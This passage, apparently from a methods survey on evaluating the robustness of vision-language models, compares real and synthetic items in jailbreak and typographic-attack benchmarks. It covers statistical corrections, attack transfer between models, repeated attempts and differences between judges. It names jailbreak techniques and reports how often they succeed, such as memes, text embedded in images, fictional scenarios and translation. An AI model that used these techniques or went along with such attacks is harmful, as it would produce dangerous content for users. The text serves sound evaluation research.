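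The conclusion also covers only a narrow kind of synthetic item. In SynthSCAM, only the lettering is artificial, since people chose the objects, placed the notes and took the photographs. ImageNet-T adds words directly to the photograph, and many jailbreak benchmarks generate the entire picture. SCAM's results can't show whether results on either of these kinds would match results on real scenes as closely.

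### Memes and generated images

Of the 50,430 meme items in MemeSafetyBench, 46,599 have harmful instructions. To find out whether memes are more dangerous than the images in other benchmarks, Lee and colleagues took 514 of the harmful instructions and tested five models with different images attached. The synthetic images came from MM-SafetyBench. The table gives the shares of responses that the automated judge classified as harmful. The no-image average is recalculated from the five models' rates, because the published figure of 31.6% doesn't match them:

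| Model | No image | Text as image | Generated picture | Picture and text | Meme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.6% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 69.7% | 73.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 50.2% | 65.4% | 67.5% | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.5% | 45.9% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 15.6% | 31.5% | 32.1% | 36.4% | 45.1% |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 34.2% | 35.4% | 32.5% | 38.1% | 44.8% |
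| **Average** | **33.6%** | **48.3%** | **51.2%** | **54.2%** | **59.0%** |

Lee and colleagues conclude that models are more vulnerable to memes than to synthetic images, and that benchmarks built on artificial images may underestimate the danger. No other image type beat memes on any model, but their average lead over the closest synthetic type, a generated picture with text, is only 4.8 points. The margin of error on that lead is probably between about ±3 points, which assumes the five models' results are independent, and ±6, which assumes all five succeed and fail on the same instructions.

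Attaching a meme raised the average rate of harmful responses by 25.3 points, and attaching a synthetic image with text raised it by 20.6 points, about four fifths as much. The models ranked in the same order with both types of image, except that the two InternVL models, which were only 0.4 points apart with memes, changed places.

#### Relevance and realism

The comparison was not a fair test of realism because the memes were also more relevant to the instructions than the synthetic images were. GPT-4o wrote each instruction from the meme and a list of keywords taken from it. For the synthetic images, Lee and colleagues selected categories that exist in both benchmarks and paired each instruction with a random image from MM-SafetyBench, so an instruction to write a particular scam email could come with a picture about another kind of fraud.

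Two of the four combinations needed to separate relevance from realism are missing:

| | Related to the instruction | Drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| **Meme** | Tested | Not tested |
| **Synthetic image** | Not tested | Tested |

Testing both randomly chosen memes and a picture generated for each instruction would take only 1,028 more responses per model. Relevance would not explain the original memes' lead if the random memes produced as many harmful responses, and realism would not explain it if the generated pictures did.

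A related image could add context that helps the model carry out a harmful instruction, or it could make the danger easier to recognize and prompt a refusal, so it isn't obvious whether relevance makes the model more or less likely to comply.

The synthetic images were also at a disadvantage. MM-SafetyBench's images are designed to supply a phrase that is missing from the text, but here the instruction was already complete, and the image, chosen at random, showed a phrase from a different request. A text image raised LLaVA-1.6-7B's rate by 15 points, whereas Liu and colleagues found a 44-point rise for the earlier LLaVA-1.5-7B on harmful acts. We can't compare these figures precisely because the models and requests differ.

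#### The effect of a longer conversation

Lee and colleagues repeated the test, but asked the model to describe the image before giving it the harmful instruction. The average harmful-response rate was then 45.3% with text images, 39.8% with generated pictures, 46.5% with pictures and text, and 47.0% with memes. Memes' lead over the closest synthetic type shrank to half a percentage point, and on two of the five models memes had a lower rate than pictures with text.

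A general claim about memes is hard to defend because their lead depends heavily on whether the model describes the image first. If memes were more dangerous simply because they are real, that step should matter less. Describing the image may make its meaning explicit, so that a meme's indirect message no longer gives it an advantage.

#### Levels and increases

The 514 instructions come only from categories shared with MM-SafetyBench, and they were harder than the benchmark as a whole. With memes, the five models averaged a harmful-response rate of 59.0% on this subset and 50.4% on all the harmful instructions. Without images, the rates were 33.6% and 22.0%. Memes raised the rate by 25.3 points on the subset and 28.3 points overall, and these increases are much closer together than the rates themselves. Differences between paired conditions may therefore apply to another mix of categories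 better than failure rates do, so it makes sense to compare synthetic and real items by how much each adds to a common baseline, as well as by their raw rates.

### When synthetic images were easier to jailbreak

Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite of the meme result in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*. They built MIS, a set of items that each pair two images with a harmless-sounding text. The danger comes from combining the images. For example, a picture of a camera and one of a bedroom can together imply illegal surveillance.

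Most of the images come from Stable Diffusion 3.5. The pictures in the "easy" items show something openly dangerous, while each picture in the "hard" items is harmless by itself. For another 100 items, Ding and colleagues searched a large collection of web images for pictures of the required objects. GPT-4o judged the responses. The averages in the table are calculated from the published rates of 14 models.

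| Images | Items | Average of 14 models | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, easy | 1,675 | 78.0% | 46.2% | 37.3% |
| Generated, hard | 510 | 79.6% | 65.3% | 39.4% |
| Real | 100 | 70.0% | 42.0% | 21.0% |

All 14 models had a lower attack success rate on the real images than on the easy generated ones, and 13 had a lower rate on the real images than on the hard generated ones. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all the models answered the same 100 real items. If those items happened to be mild, every model would score better on them. For a single model with a failure rate of 70%, the margin of error on 100 items is ±9 points, about as large as the difference between the real and generated images.

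Ding and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. The real images were generally simpler and contained only the required objects, and they were probably closer to the models' training data, which would help a model recognise the danger. A generator could draw equally simple pictures, so the first reason does not depend on whether the images are real or synthetic. Comparing the 100 real items with generated versions of the same requests would remove differences between requests, and asking the generator for plain pictures would test the effect of simplicity.

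The models ranked in much the same order on both kinds of image. The rank correlation between the easy generated items and the real ones is 0.90, despite the wide margins on the real set. Three of the 14 models were far more robust than the rest on both kinds, which accounts for some of the correlation.

Synthetic and real images also led to the same conclusion about whether a defence worked. Ding and colleagues trained four models on example responses that reason about the danger in generated image pairs. Afterwards, the models failed on less than 2% of the generated test items and on 0% to 2% of the real ones. InternVL2.5-8B failed on 76 of the 100 real items before training and on none after it. By the rule of three, its true failure rate on such items could still be as high as about 3%.

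Greater caution explains part of this improvement. On another benchmark, the share of harmless situations that the InternVL model handled correctly fell from 99.7% before training to 87.7% after. Even so, training on synthetic pictures clearly changed the model's behaviour on real ones. An effect this large is much easier to confirm across two kinds of image than a difference of a few points between two models.

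### Comparisons without attacks

Two other studies compared real and synthetic images in tests without attacks. They show that generated or rendered images can be harder for reasons unrelated to any attack, but they don't show how an attack success rate would change.

Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025), in *What's in Common?*, gave models two pictures and asked which objects appeared in both. Their benchmark, Common-O, has about 10,500 such pairs, 45% of them photographs and 55% scenes rendered in a video-game engine. Four machine-learning experts took the photographs, mostly against simple backgrounds. Models generally did worse on the rendered pairs.

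The rendered scenes also had more unusual contents, such as green marble backgrounds or a rubber duck the size of a remote control. Ross and colleagues list these differences as a possible reason for the result, along with how much the rendered images differ from the models' training data. The test therefore doesn't show that rendering itself makes an image harder.

The accuracy gap between real and synthetic pairs was smaller for the weaker models. This could partly be a floor effect, because a model that rarely answers correctly can't have a large gap. If a model gets 5% of all pairs right, it can get at most 11% of the real ones right, so its gap can't exceed 11 points. The best model, GPT-4o, answered 35% of the pairs correctly and could have had a much larger gap. A small gap between two versions of a benchmark is informative only if the models' scores allow a larger one.

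*Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (Mushkani, 2026) compares models' descriptions of Montreal street scenes with those of local residents. Twelve people from seven community organisations described 50 photographs and 50 photorealistic generated scenes on 30 points, such as lighting, seating and overall impression. All seven models agreed with the residents more often on the photographs than on the generated scenes.

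Here the correct answers could have changed along with the images. Each scene had one to three descriptions, and the majority choice was taken as correct. If the residents found the generated scenes harder to interpret, they would have answered less consistently and the models would have agreed with them less, even if the models understood both kinds of image equally well. This is a serious possibility because Mushkani found that models generally agreed more with people on points where people agreed with each other. Reporting agreement between people separately for the photographs and the generated scenes would help show whether this happened.

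The same problem can arise in a jailbreak benchmark. If people disagree about whether a generated picture makes a request dangerous, a difference in failure rates between real and synthetic items may come from the labels.

### Digital and printed attacks

SynthSCAM's words exist only digitally. A printed attack would also have to work despite the effects of the printer, lighting, angle and camera. SCAM changes the lettering and removes these physical steps at the same time, so its results can't show which change caused the differences.

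To separate these effects, researchers could make a third version by printing the same words in the same font, sticking them to the notes and photographing the scenes again. Comparing it with the digital version would show the effect of the physical steps, and comparing it with the handwritten version would show the effect of the lettering. A few hundred scenes would be enough to detect a gap as large as the 10 points in the CLIP-type results.

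The most useful figure for such a test is the survival rate, the share of successful digital attacks that still succeed in physical form:

survival rate = scenes where both attacks succeed/scenes where the digital attack succeeds

In SCAM, the survival rate from the digital font to handwriting was 69% for CLIP-type models and 68% for generative ones. Evaluators should also report the number of attacks that work only in physical form, because the survival rate excludes them. SCAM had an average of 18 such attacks per CLIP-type model and 124 per generative model.

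Small optimised pixel changes would probably survive printing and photographing much less often than words would. A slightly blurred word still misleads a model as long as the model can read it. The smallest effective pixel changes can disappear when software rounds the colours to save the file, and printing and photographing an image alters it far more. A digital benchmark of pixel changes is therefore weak evidence about physical attacks unless the designer has printed and photographed a sample.

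### What predicts agreement

Synthetic and real items are most likely to give the same result if the synthetic version keeps whatever makes the model fail. In a typographic attack, this is mainly a readable word that names a wrong answer, which software can easily reproduce. In a jailbreak item, it may be an indirect message, a detail of the scene or the link between the picture and the request. Generators can miss any of these, so weaker agreement is the safer assumption for jailbreak items until a paired test shows otherwise.

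The synthetic text also has to be as strong a cue as the real text. The computer font in SynthSCAM may have been a stronger cue than handwriting for CLIP-type models, which would explain why it fooled them more often. A designer could try to correct this by using fonts that imitate handwriting, or by varying the text's size and contrast until the average failure rate matches that of a photographed sample. Matching the average would not fix the differences between models. If one model reads poor handwriting better than another, a single level of contrast can't reproduce both models' failure rates.

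Agreement also depends on the models under test. Models with similar training and reading ability should react similarly to synthetic text, so their order would change less for a given difference in accuracy. A result from 2025 may not hold for later models, because as models get better at reading handwriting, the gap between the two versions of SCAM could shrink, or reverse as it did for the average generative model.

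Whether an image is synthetic or real is therefore a poor predictor of the result by itself. Memes differ from generated pictures in humour, layout and familiarity, and photographs from a web search differ from generated ones in how much they show. A designer testing whether generated images can replace photographs should change only how the image is made and keep the object, the request, the answer options and the judge the same. Publishing the four counts from the scene-by-scene comparison for every model would let readers check the averages, the ranking and the individual failures from the same data.

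## Estimating real-world robustness from a small real set and a large synthetic one

A designer can estimate a model's real-world failure rate by measuring it on thousands of synthetic items, then correcting the result with a smaller set of scenes that exist both as photographs and as synthetic images. The correction is needed because the synthetic rate is precise but may be wrong for real scenes. A few hundred photographs alone would give an unbiased but imprecise rate.

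### The paired correction

Suppose n scenes have both a real and a synthetic version, and N other scenes have only a synthetic one. The corrected estimate is:

corrected rate = synthetic rate on the N scenes + (real rate on the n pairs − synthetic rate on the n pairs)

In an invented example, a model fails on 42% of 2,000 synthetic-only scenes. On 200 paired scenes, it fails on 32% of the photographs and 45% of the synthetic versions. Adding the difference of −13 points to the 42% gives a corrected rate of 29%. This is lower than the 32% from the photographs alone because the paired scenes seem slightly harder than average. The model fails on 45% of their synthetic versions, compared with 42% of the synthetic-only scenes.

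Survey statisticians have long used this calculation under the name "difference estimator". Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it into a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. Their method also covers medians and regression coefficients. In a robustness benchmark, the "prediction" for a photograph is the model's result on the synthetic version of the same scene. The 95% confidence interval for an average is:

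corrected rate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (F − Y)/n + variance of F/N)

Here Y is 1 if the model fails on the real version of a scene and 0 if it doesn't, and F is the same for the synthetic version. The interval is valid for large samples even if F predicts Y poorly, as long as both sets of scenes are random samples from the same population. But poor predictions can make the interval wider than one computed from the real items alone.

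### Tuning the correction

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, dealt with this weakness by adding a coefficient, here called β, that sets how much the synthetic results count:

estimate = Ȳ − β(F̄_n − F̄_N)

Ȳ is the real failure rate on the pairs, F̄_n is the synthetic rate on the same pairs, and F̄_N is the rate on the synthetic-only scenes. Statisticians call F a control variate. With β = 1, the estimate is the plain correction, and with β = 0, it doesn't use the synthetic items. F̄_n and F̄_N have the same expected value, so their difference averages out to zero and the estimate is unbiased for any fixed β.

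The best β is the one that minimises the variance. The estimate is the average of Y − βF over n pairs plus β times an independent average over N scenes, so its variance is:

variance = [σ² − 2β Cov(Y, F) + β²σ_F²]/n + β²σ_F²/N

where σ² is the variance of Y and σ_F² that of F. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives:

β = N/(N + n) × Cov(Y, F)/σ_F²

Putting this back into the formula gives:

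variance = (σ²/n) × [1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)]

In this formula, ρ is the correlation between the real and synthetic results for the same scene. As N grows, the variance approaches σ²(1 − ρ²)/n. Unlimited synthetic data therefore makes an estimate from n real items as precise as one from n/(1 − ρ²) real items alone. That is 5.3 times as many items at ρ = 0.9, but only 1.1 times as many at ρ = 0.3.

An evaluator has to estimate β from the pairs, which adds some error. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed results, the tuned correction helps only above a minimum number of pairs and always does worse than real data alone if ρ is zero. With unlimited synthetic data, the minimum is about 2 + 1/ρ², or about six pairs at ρ = 0.5 and 100 at ρ = 0.1. Yes-or-no results aren't normally distributed, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

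### What the correction would gain on SCAM

Westerhoff and colleagues don't report ρ for SCAM and SynthSCAM, but it follows from the scene-by-scene counts that Westerhoff and colleagues averaged over each group of models. For yes-or-no results:

ρ = (both succeed × neither succeeds − only real × only synthetic)/√(product of the four row and column totals)

For CLIP-type models this is (341 × 648 − 18 × 154)/√(359 × 802 × 495 × 666), or 0.71. The figures in the next table are calculations from the averaged counts, not published results.

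| | CLIP-type | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, handwritten | 30.9% | 28.0% |
| Attack success rate, synthetic | 42.6% | 25.6% |
| Correlation ρ | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Best β with unlimited synthetic data | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Value of each real item, plain correction | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Value of each real item, tuned correction | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Margin with 200 photographs alone | ±6.4 points | ±6.2 points |
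| Margin with 2,000 more synthetic scenes (tuned) | ±4.7 points | ±5.4 points |
| Margin with unlimited synthetic scenes (tuned) | ±4.5 points | ±5.3 points |

Even unlimited synthetic data would at most double the value of the photographs for CLIP-type models, and 2,000 scenes would provide most of that gain. The correction helps less for generative models, even though their average failure rates on the real and synthetic versions are closer. The correction removes any constant gap between the versions, but disagreement on individual scenes limits the gain.

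Tuning matters most for the generative models. With fewer than about 15 synthetic-only scenes per pair, the plain correction would give a less precise estimate than the photographs alone.

These correlations come from averages over many models, so a single model's could be quite different. For CLIP-type models, the number of scenes in which both attacks succeed averages 341, with a standard deviation of 151. Averaging can also create correlation. Suppose one model fails on 10% of scenes and another on 50%, in both the real and synthetic versions, and that for each model, failure on a real scene is unrelated to failure on its synthetic version. Each model's ρ is zero, but averaging their tables gives a ρ of 0.19. An evaluator should therefore calculate ρ separately for each model.

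Repeated words and photographers would widen these margins too, because they treat scenes as independent.

### When the correction gives the wrong answer

The paired scenes have to represent both the synthetic set and the real situations the evaluator cares about. If they don't, the estimate can be badly wrong despite a narrow margin of error.

In this invented example, the target consists of equal numbers of household and traffic scenes:

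| | Real failure rate | Synthetic failure rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household scenes | 20% | 30% | −10 points |
| Traffic scenes | 50% | 40% | +10 points |
| **Overall** | **35%** | **35%** | **0 points** |

If all the paired scenes are from households, the plain correction subtracts 10 points and gives 25%, when the true value is 35%. A tuned correction with β = 0.6 gives 23%. If 10% of the pairs were traffic scenes, the plain estimate would be 27%, still 8 points too low.

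An evaluator can avoid this by correcting each category separately and combining the results using the category weights. This requires real items in every category, and the estimate for a small category stays imprecise. With SCAM's average values for CLIP-type models, 20 pairs and unlimited synthetic items would give a margin of error of about ±14 points, compared with ±20 for the 20 photographs alone.

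If a category has no real items, there is no way to measure the gap between its synthetic and real failure rates directly. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) proposes estimating the gap from earlier tasks that have both kinds of data. This requires the new task to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning there is no systematic reason for its gap to differ. In the example, applying the household gap to traffic scenes would give an estimated failure rate of 30% when the true rate is 50%. For severe harms that nobody can responsibly stage or collect, it is safer to report the synthetic rate separately and label it uncorrected.

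Choosing pairs by their synthetic results causes a similar error. Suppose a developer photographs only the scenes in which the synthetic attack fools a CLIP-type model. On SCAM's averages, 31.1% of these attacks do not fool the model when handwritten. The plain correction would subtract 31.1 points from the synthetic failure rate of 42.6% and give 11.5%, although the true rate is 30.9%. To correct the failure rate, the developer also needs photographs of scenes in which the synthetic attack did not fool the model.

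The synthetic-only scenes can be unrepresentative too. If their text were larger than in the pairs and the model failed on 60% of them instead of 42.6%, the estimate would rise by about 10 points with a β of 0.6. Comparing F̄_n with F̄_N is a simple check, since a difference much larger than sampling error means the two sets differ.

The data alone cannot show whether the photographs represent the real-world cases of interest. For example, photographs of sticky notes can correct a synthetic benchmark's estimate towards the failure rate on sticky notes, but not towards the rate on printed road signs.

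### Dividing a budget between real and synthetic items

Suppose a real item costs k times as much as a synthetic one. Let M = N + n be the total number of synthetic items, including the synthetic versions of the photographed scenes. In units of one synthetic item, the budget is B = kn + M. The variance of the tuned estimate can be written as:

variance = σ² × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/M]

At the best split, spending one more unit on photographs reduces the variance as much as spending it on synthetic items. The reductions per unit are σ²(1 − ρ²)/(kn²) and σ²ρ²/M². Setting them equal gives:

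M/n = ρ√k/√(1 − ρ²)

The ratio grows with the square root of k, so a hundredfold difference in cost justifies far fewer than 100 synthetic items per photograph. With k = 100 and a budget that would pay for 500 photographs alone, SCAM's average correlations give:

| | CLIP-type | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic items per photograph | 10 | 6 |
| Photographs | 454 | 471 |
| Synthetic items | 4,558 | 2,858 |
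| Margin | ±3.1 points | ±3.6 points |
| Margin with 500 photographs alone | ±4.1 points | ±3.9 points |

Most of the budget should still go to photographs. An evaluator could match the precision of the 500 photographs at about 60% of their cost for CLIP-type models and 82% for generative ones. If ρ were below about 0.2, spending the whole budget on photographs would be better.

A cost ratio of 100 may be too optimistic for items like SynthSCAM's, because someone has to photograph each scene before software can add the word. A designer could add digital notes to existing photographs instead, but would then have to measure ρ again for this different kind of synthetic item. Putting many words on one photograph would also be cheap, but those items would form a cluster.

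Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived the best split for the plain correction. If e is the average squared difference between the two results, the share of items that should get the expensive measurement is:

share = √[(1/k) × e/(σ² − e)]

For yes-or-no results, e is the share of scenes where the two measurements differ. With k = 100 and SCAM's averages, an evaluator should photograph 15% of the scenes for CLIP-type models and 40% for generative ones. The tuned correction lowers these shares to 10% and 16%. In the plain correction, the cheap measurement isn't worth using if e is more than k/(k + 1) of σ², and the generative models are close to that limit.

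The same paper also recommends choosing each item to measure with probability proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. The evaluator then divides each observed difference by that probability to keep the estimate unbiased. For CLIP-type models, the synthetic result differs from the result on the photograph in 31% of scenes where the synthetic attack succeeds but only 3% of those where it fails. An evaluator should therefore be about 3.4 times as likely to photograph a scene from the first group. According to the paper's error formula, with a very large synthetic set this would reduce the variance by about a quarter compared with choosing scenes at random, but by only about 4% for generative models.

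### Savings in published evaluations

Researchers have applied these methods to robots, self-driving cars and language models, but the studies described here don't include image-text attacks. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined real tests of cars and a four-legged robot with simulations. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) did the same for a robot arm that picks up objects. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) combined people's preferences between two language models' answers with automated ratings.

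| Study | Real measurement | ρ | Real measurements saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Car's distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections | 0.995 | 83% |
| Badithela and colleagues | Robot arm, first control system | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Badithela and colleagues | Robot arm, second control system | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Human preference, evaluator with extra training | About 0.50 | Up to 24.8% |
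| Zhou and colleagues | Human preference, ready-made evaluator | About 0.35 | Up to 12.2% |
| Luo and colleagues | Walking robot's speed error | 0.07 | Almost none |
| Badithela and colleagues | Second control system, easier starting positions | −0.05 | None |

The correlations for the language models follow from the reported savings, which equal ρ². For the car, 138 paired drives and 781 extra simulations gave the same precision as 807 real drives. The simulator reconstructed recorded drives almost exactly. SCAM's correlations are closer to those for the robot arm.

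At ρ = 0.72, the formula for unlimited synthetic data predicts a saving of 52%, about twice what Badithela and colleagues found for the robot arm. They used a plain correction with 60 pairs, at most 700 extra simulations, and wider confidence intervals that remain valid in small samples. In a separate test with two simulators, they found that the usual control-variate intervals could contain the true value less often as the number of simulations grew. With only a few dozen pairs, a designer should use intervals made for small samples, even though the saving is smaller.

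The objects in the extra simulations also came from a different collection than the 120 real objects. The researchers removed simulated objects with no real counterpart, but the two sets may still differ, so the condition that both come from the same population holds only approximately.

A benchmark designer may be able to increase ρ without adding real items. Badithela and colleagues averaged 20 simulations with slightly different starting positions for each real trial. The designer could similarly render each word in several fonts and average the results. Luo and colleagues used 50 of the walking robot's 200 pairs to train a model that predicted the real result from the simulation and the robot's instructions. This raised ρ from 0.07 to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6% overall because those 50 pairs no longer counted towards the estimate.

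Comparing two models depends on a different correlation. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) studied this for machine translation in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, with human scores as the real measurement and automatic scores as the proxy. The fraction of human annotation saved is approximately the squared correlation between the two systems' difference in human scores and their difference in automatic scores on the same text. For SCAM, the relevant correlation would be between one model's lead over another on each photograph and its lead on the synthetic version. The correction would remove the bias that put Gemma3-12B ahead of LLaVA-7B on SynthSCAM, but the averaged counts don't show how precise the corrected comparison would be. If the correlation between the leads were 0.3, even unlimited synthetic scenes would reduce the number of photographs needed by only 9%.

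## Fixed attack sets: transfer, repeated attempts and ageing

Even a corrected failure rate covers only the kinds of attack in the benchmark. Real attackers can try something else after a refusal, and developers can train their models on a benchmark once it is public. A score on a fixed set of attacks may therefore overstate a model's robustness from the start, and it usually becomes less informative with age.

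### Stored attacks and adaptive attackers

A fixed attack set contains attacks its designers made in advance, and every model gets the same ones. SCAM and PHANTOM both work this way. The alternative is to run an attack method against each model separately, using the model's responses to improve the next attempt.

Stored attack sets make comparisons between models fairer and save computation, because designers run the search for attacks only once. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang and colleagues point out that fresh attacks give each model different prompts, often produced with different amounts of computation. Small changes in an attack's settings can also alter its success rate considerably.

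However, we learn more from a failure on a stored set than from a pass. A harmful response to a stored item shows a real weakness, provided the judge is right, while a refusal shows only that this item didn't work. An attacker can try another wording, image or method, and needs only one that succeeds. Someone attacking Claude Opus 4.7, for example, could switch from PHANTOM's MML method, which rarely worked on that model, to CSDJ, which usually did.

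In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each text-based defence they tested and got past most of them, including some whose developers had reported very low attack success rates. Their results don't show how often adapted attacks would get past image-text defences, but an attacker can adapt an image as well as a text.

A model can also do well on a stored set by recognising common features of jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues note that some developers may train systems to reject prompts with these features, even if the request is harmless. Such a system could still fail when an attack takes an unfamiliar form. Evaluators can check for reliance on these features by putting harmless requests into the stored set's attack formats. If the system refuses most of them, it is probably reacting to the format.

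Anyone who claims that a defence works should therefore report an adaptive test alongside the stored-set score. They should state how many attempts the attackers had, how much computing time they used and what they knew about the defence. A failed adaptive attack doesn't prove robustness, because a more skilled attacker might succeed, but it is much stronger evidence than a good score on the stored set.

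### Whether attacks transfer

An attack transfers if it was made against one model and also works on another. Fixed attack sets depend on transfer because their designers can't make attacks against every model that someone may later test.

Gallivanone and colleagues used six open models to make PHANTOM's attacks, then tried the attacks on six closed models: three versions of Claude Opus, two versions of GPT-5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The next table gives averages calculated from the published rates. Its last column shows Qwen3.6-27B, one of the open models used to make the attacks.

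| Attack family | Average of six closed models | Lowest | Highest | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAP | 32.3% | 7.9% | 49.1% | 39.8% |
| IDEATOR | 31.4% | 8.8% | 52.6% | 18.8% |
| MML | 46.3% | 2.8% | 84.6% | 86.1% |
| FC ATTACK | 61.8% | 37.0% | 71.4% | 77.3% |
| CSDJ | 76.5% | 66.2% | 83.2% | 69.4% |

Averaged over the five families, the closed models failed on 50% of the items and Qwen3.6-27B on 58%. The attacks lost surprisingly little effectiveness on models whose internals the attackers could not access.

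These figures probably overstate how well an average attack transfers, because after preliminary tests Gallivanone and colleagues concentrated on the four open models whose attacks transferred best. Those four account for 80% of the released items. The averages also don't show how often the closed models would have answered the same requests without an attack.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They optimised images to make a model comply with many different harmful requests, and tested them on more than 40 open models. Each image worked on the model it was made for but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same image network or the same language model. An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but on no model outside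 the group.

They found transfer only between very similar models. In one test, four models started from identical components and had overlapping training data. Claude 3 Opus scored their answers for being both harmful and useful. An image made for one model raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, while the attacked model scored about 87.5%. In another test, they attacked a model after one pass through its training data and then trained it further. After three passes, the image raised its score only from about 30% to 40%.

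The kind of attack is the most likely reason for the difference between the two studies. Three of PHANTOM's attack families put harmful text inside an image, and any model that can read the text receives the same request. Those three averaged 62% on the closed models, compared with 32% for the other two. An optimised image instead exploits details of how a particular model processes pixels. In tests by Wang and colleagues, images optimised against a substitute model also had little effect on CLIP.

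Other differences may contribute. Schaeffer and colleagues used a single image for many requests, whereas PHANTOM has a separate item for each request. The models tested are about two years apart, and the judges apply different standards. Running both kinds of attack on the same models, with the same judge and the plain requests as a baseline, would separate these explanations.

An evaluator can measure transfer between two models directly:

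transfer rate = items that succeed on both models/items that succeed on the source model

Suppose 500 items succeed on the source model and 150 of these also succeed on the target. The transfer rate is then 30%. If the target already complies with 20% of the same requests in plain form, the attack adds only 10 percentage points.

The source model is at a disadvantage, so designers should report its results separately. For any other model, a low failure rate on stored optimised images is very weak evidence of robustness, since such images rarely transfer. The model may still be vulnerable to images optimised on models very similar to it. Schaeffer and colleagues attacked eight such models, and the resulting images worked almost as well on their target as a direct attack. A company that deploys a lightly retrained version of a public model could be exposed in this way.

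### Repeated attempts

Most users of a chatbot can send a request more than once, and a generative model that samples its answers may refuse the first time and comply later. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a p = 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 5% for one attempt, 40% for 10 and 92% for 50. The same model can therefore have a measured attack success rate of 5% or 92%, depending on how many attempts the evaluator allows.

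Real attempts are not independent in this sense, mainly because some requests are much harder to get past a model than others. In the following invented cases, 5% of single attempts succeed on average, but the successes are distributed differently:

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every request | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% for half the requests, 0% for the rest | 5% | 33% | 50% |
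| 50% for one request in ten, 0% for the rest | 5% | 10% | 10% |

Using an average p in the formula therefore overestimates the result whenever requests differ in difficulty. The formula can also underestimate the result, because an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better on later attempts. An attacker gains nothing by repeating a prompt if the model always gives the same answer to it.

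Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect of uneven difficulty in text-only Llama 2 models. Under each of 49 settings, they sampled 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

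Judge errors accumulate over repeated attempts, as they do over several items with the same seed intent. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses, a model that never fails would have a 63% chance of at least one apparent failure in 100 attempts.

The best solution is to save every response and report success for several numbers of attempts. If c of n saved responses to a request are failures, the chance that a random group of k responses contains at least one failure is:

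1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. If 5 of 50 responses are failures, the chance that a random selection of k = 10 includes at least one failure is 69%. Averaging this chance over all requests accounts for differences in difficulty, so the evaluator doesn't have to assume that every request has the same p.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

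Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that make sense to compare and measure them accurately. Accuracy depends on the choice of requests and the judge's errors. The first condition often fails because researchers count attempts differently.

In one published comparison, an attack called Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89% and an older one, GCG, had 31%, but these figures can't show which attack is more effective. Generation Exploitation counted as successful if a response selected from 392 passed the judge, while GCG had only one response per request. If every response had just a 1% chance of success, 392 of them would include at least one success 98% of the time.

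Repeating an unaltered prompt is a strong baseline for jailbreak attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high temperature, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, the best reached 88% on that model and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their figures are not directly comparable. Some of the 160 prompts are also harmless, so the 83% is not a rate of unsafe behaviour. Researchers who allow many attempts should show that their attack works better than repeating the plain request.

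Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested how much such choices matter. They ran eight attacks on three small text-only models, with the same 50 harmful requests, and judged the responses in three ways. Keyword matching counted any response without a typical refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier assigned a risk score. Qwen3-30B, a larger language model, rated how specific and convincing each answer was and gave refusals a score of zero. Here are the success rates for three of the attacks, averaged over the three models:

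| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Fictional scenario (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| **Average of all eight attacks** | **68.3%** | **20.0%** | **26.8%** |

Translation came first under two of the judging methods and last under the third. The researchers read 50 responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the judges against independent human labels, so the differences between the judging methods alone don't prove that the Qwen3-30B figures are the most accurate.

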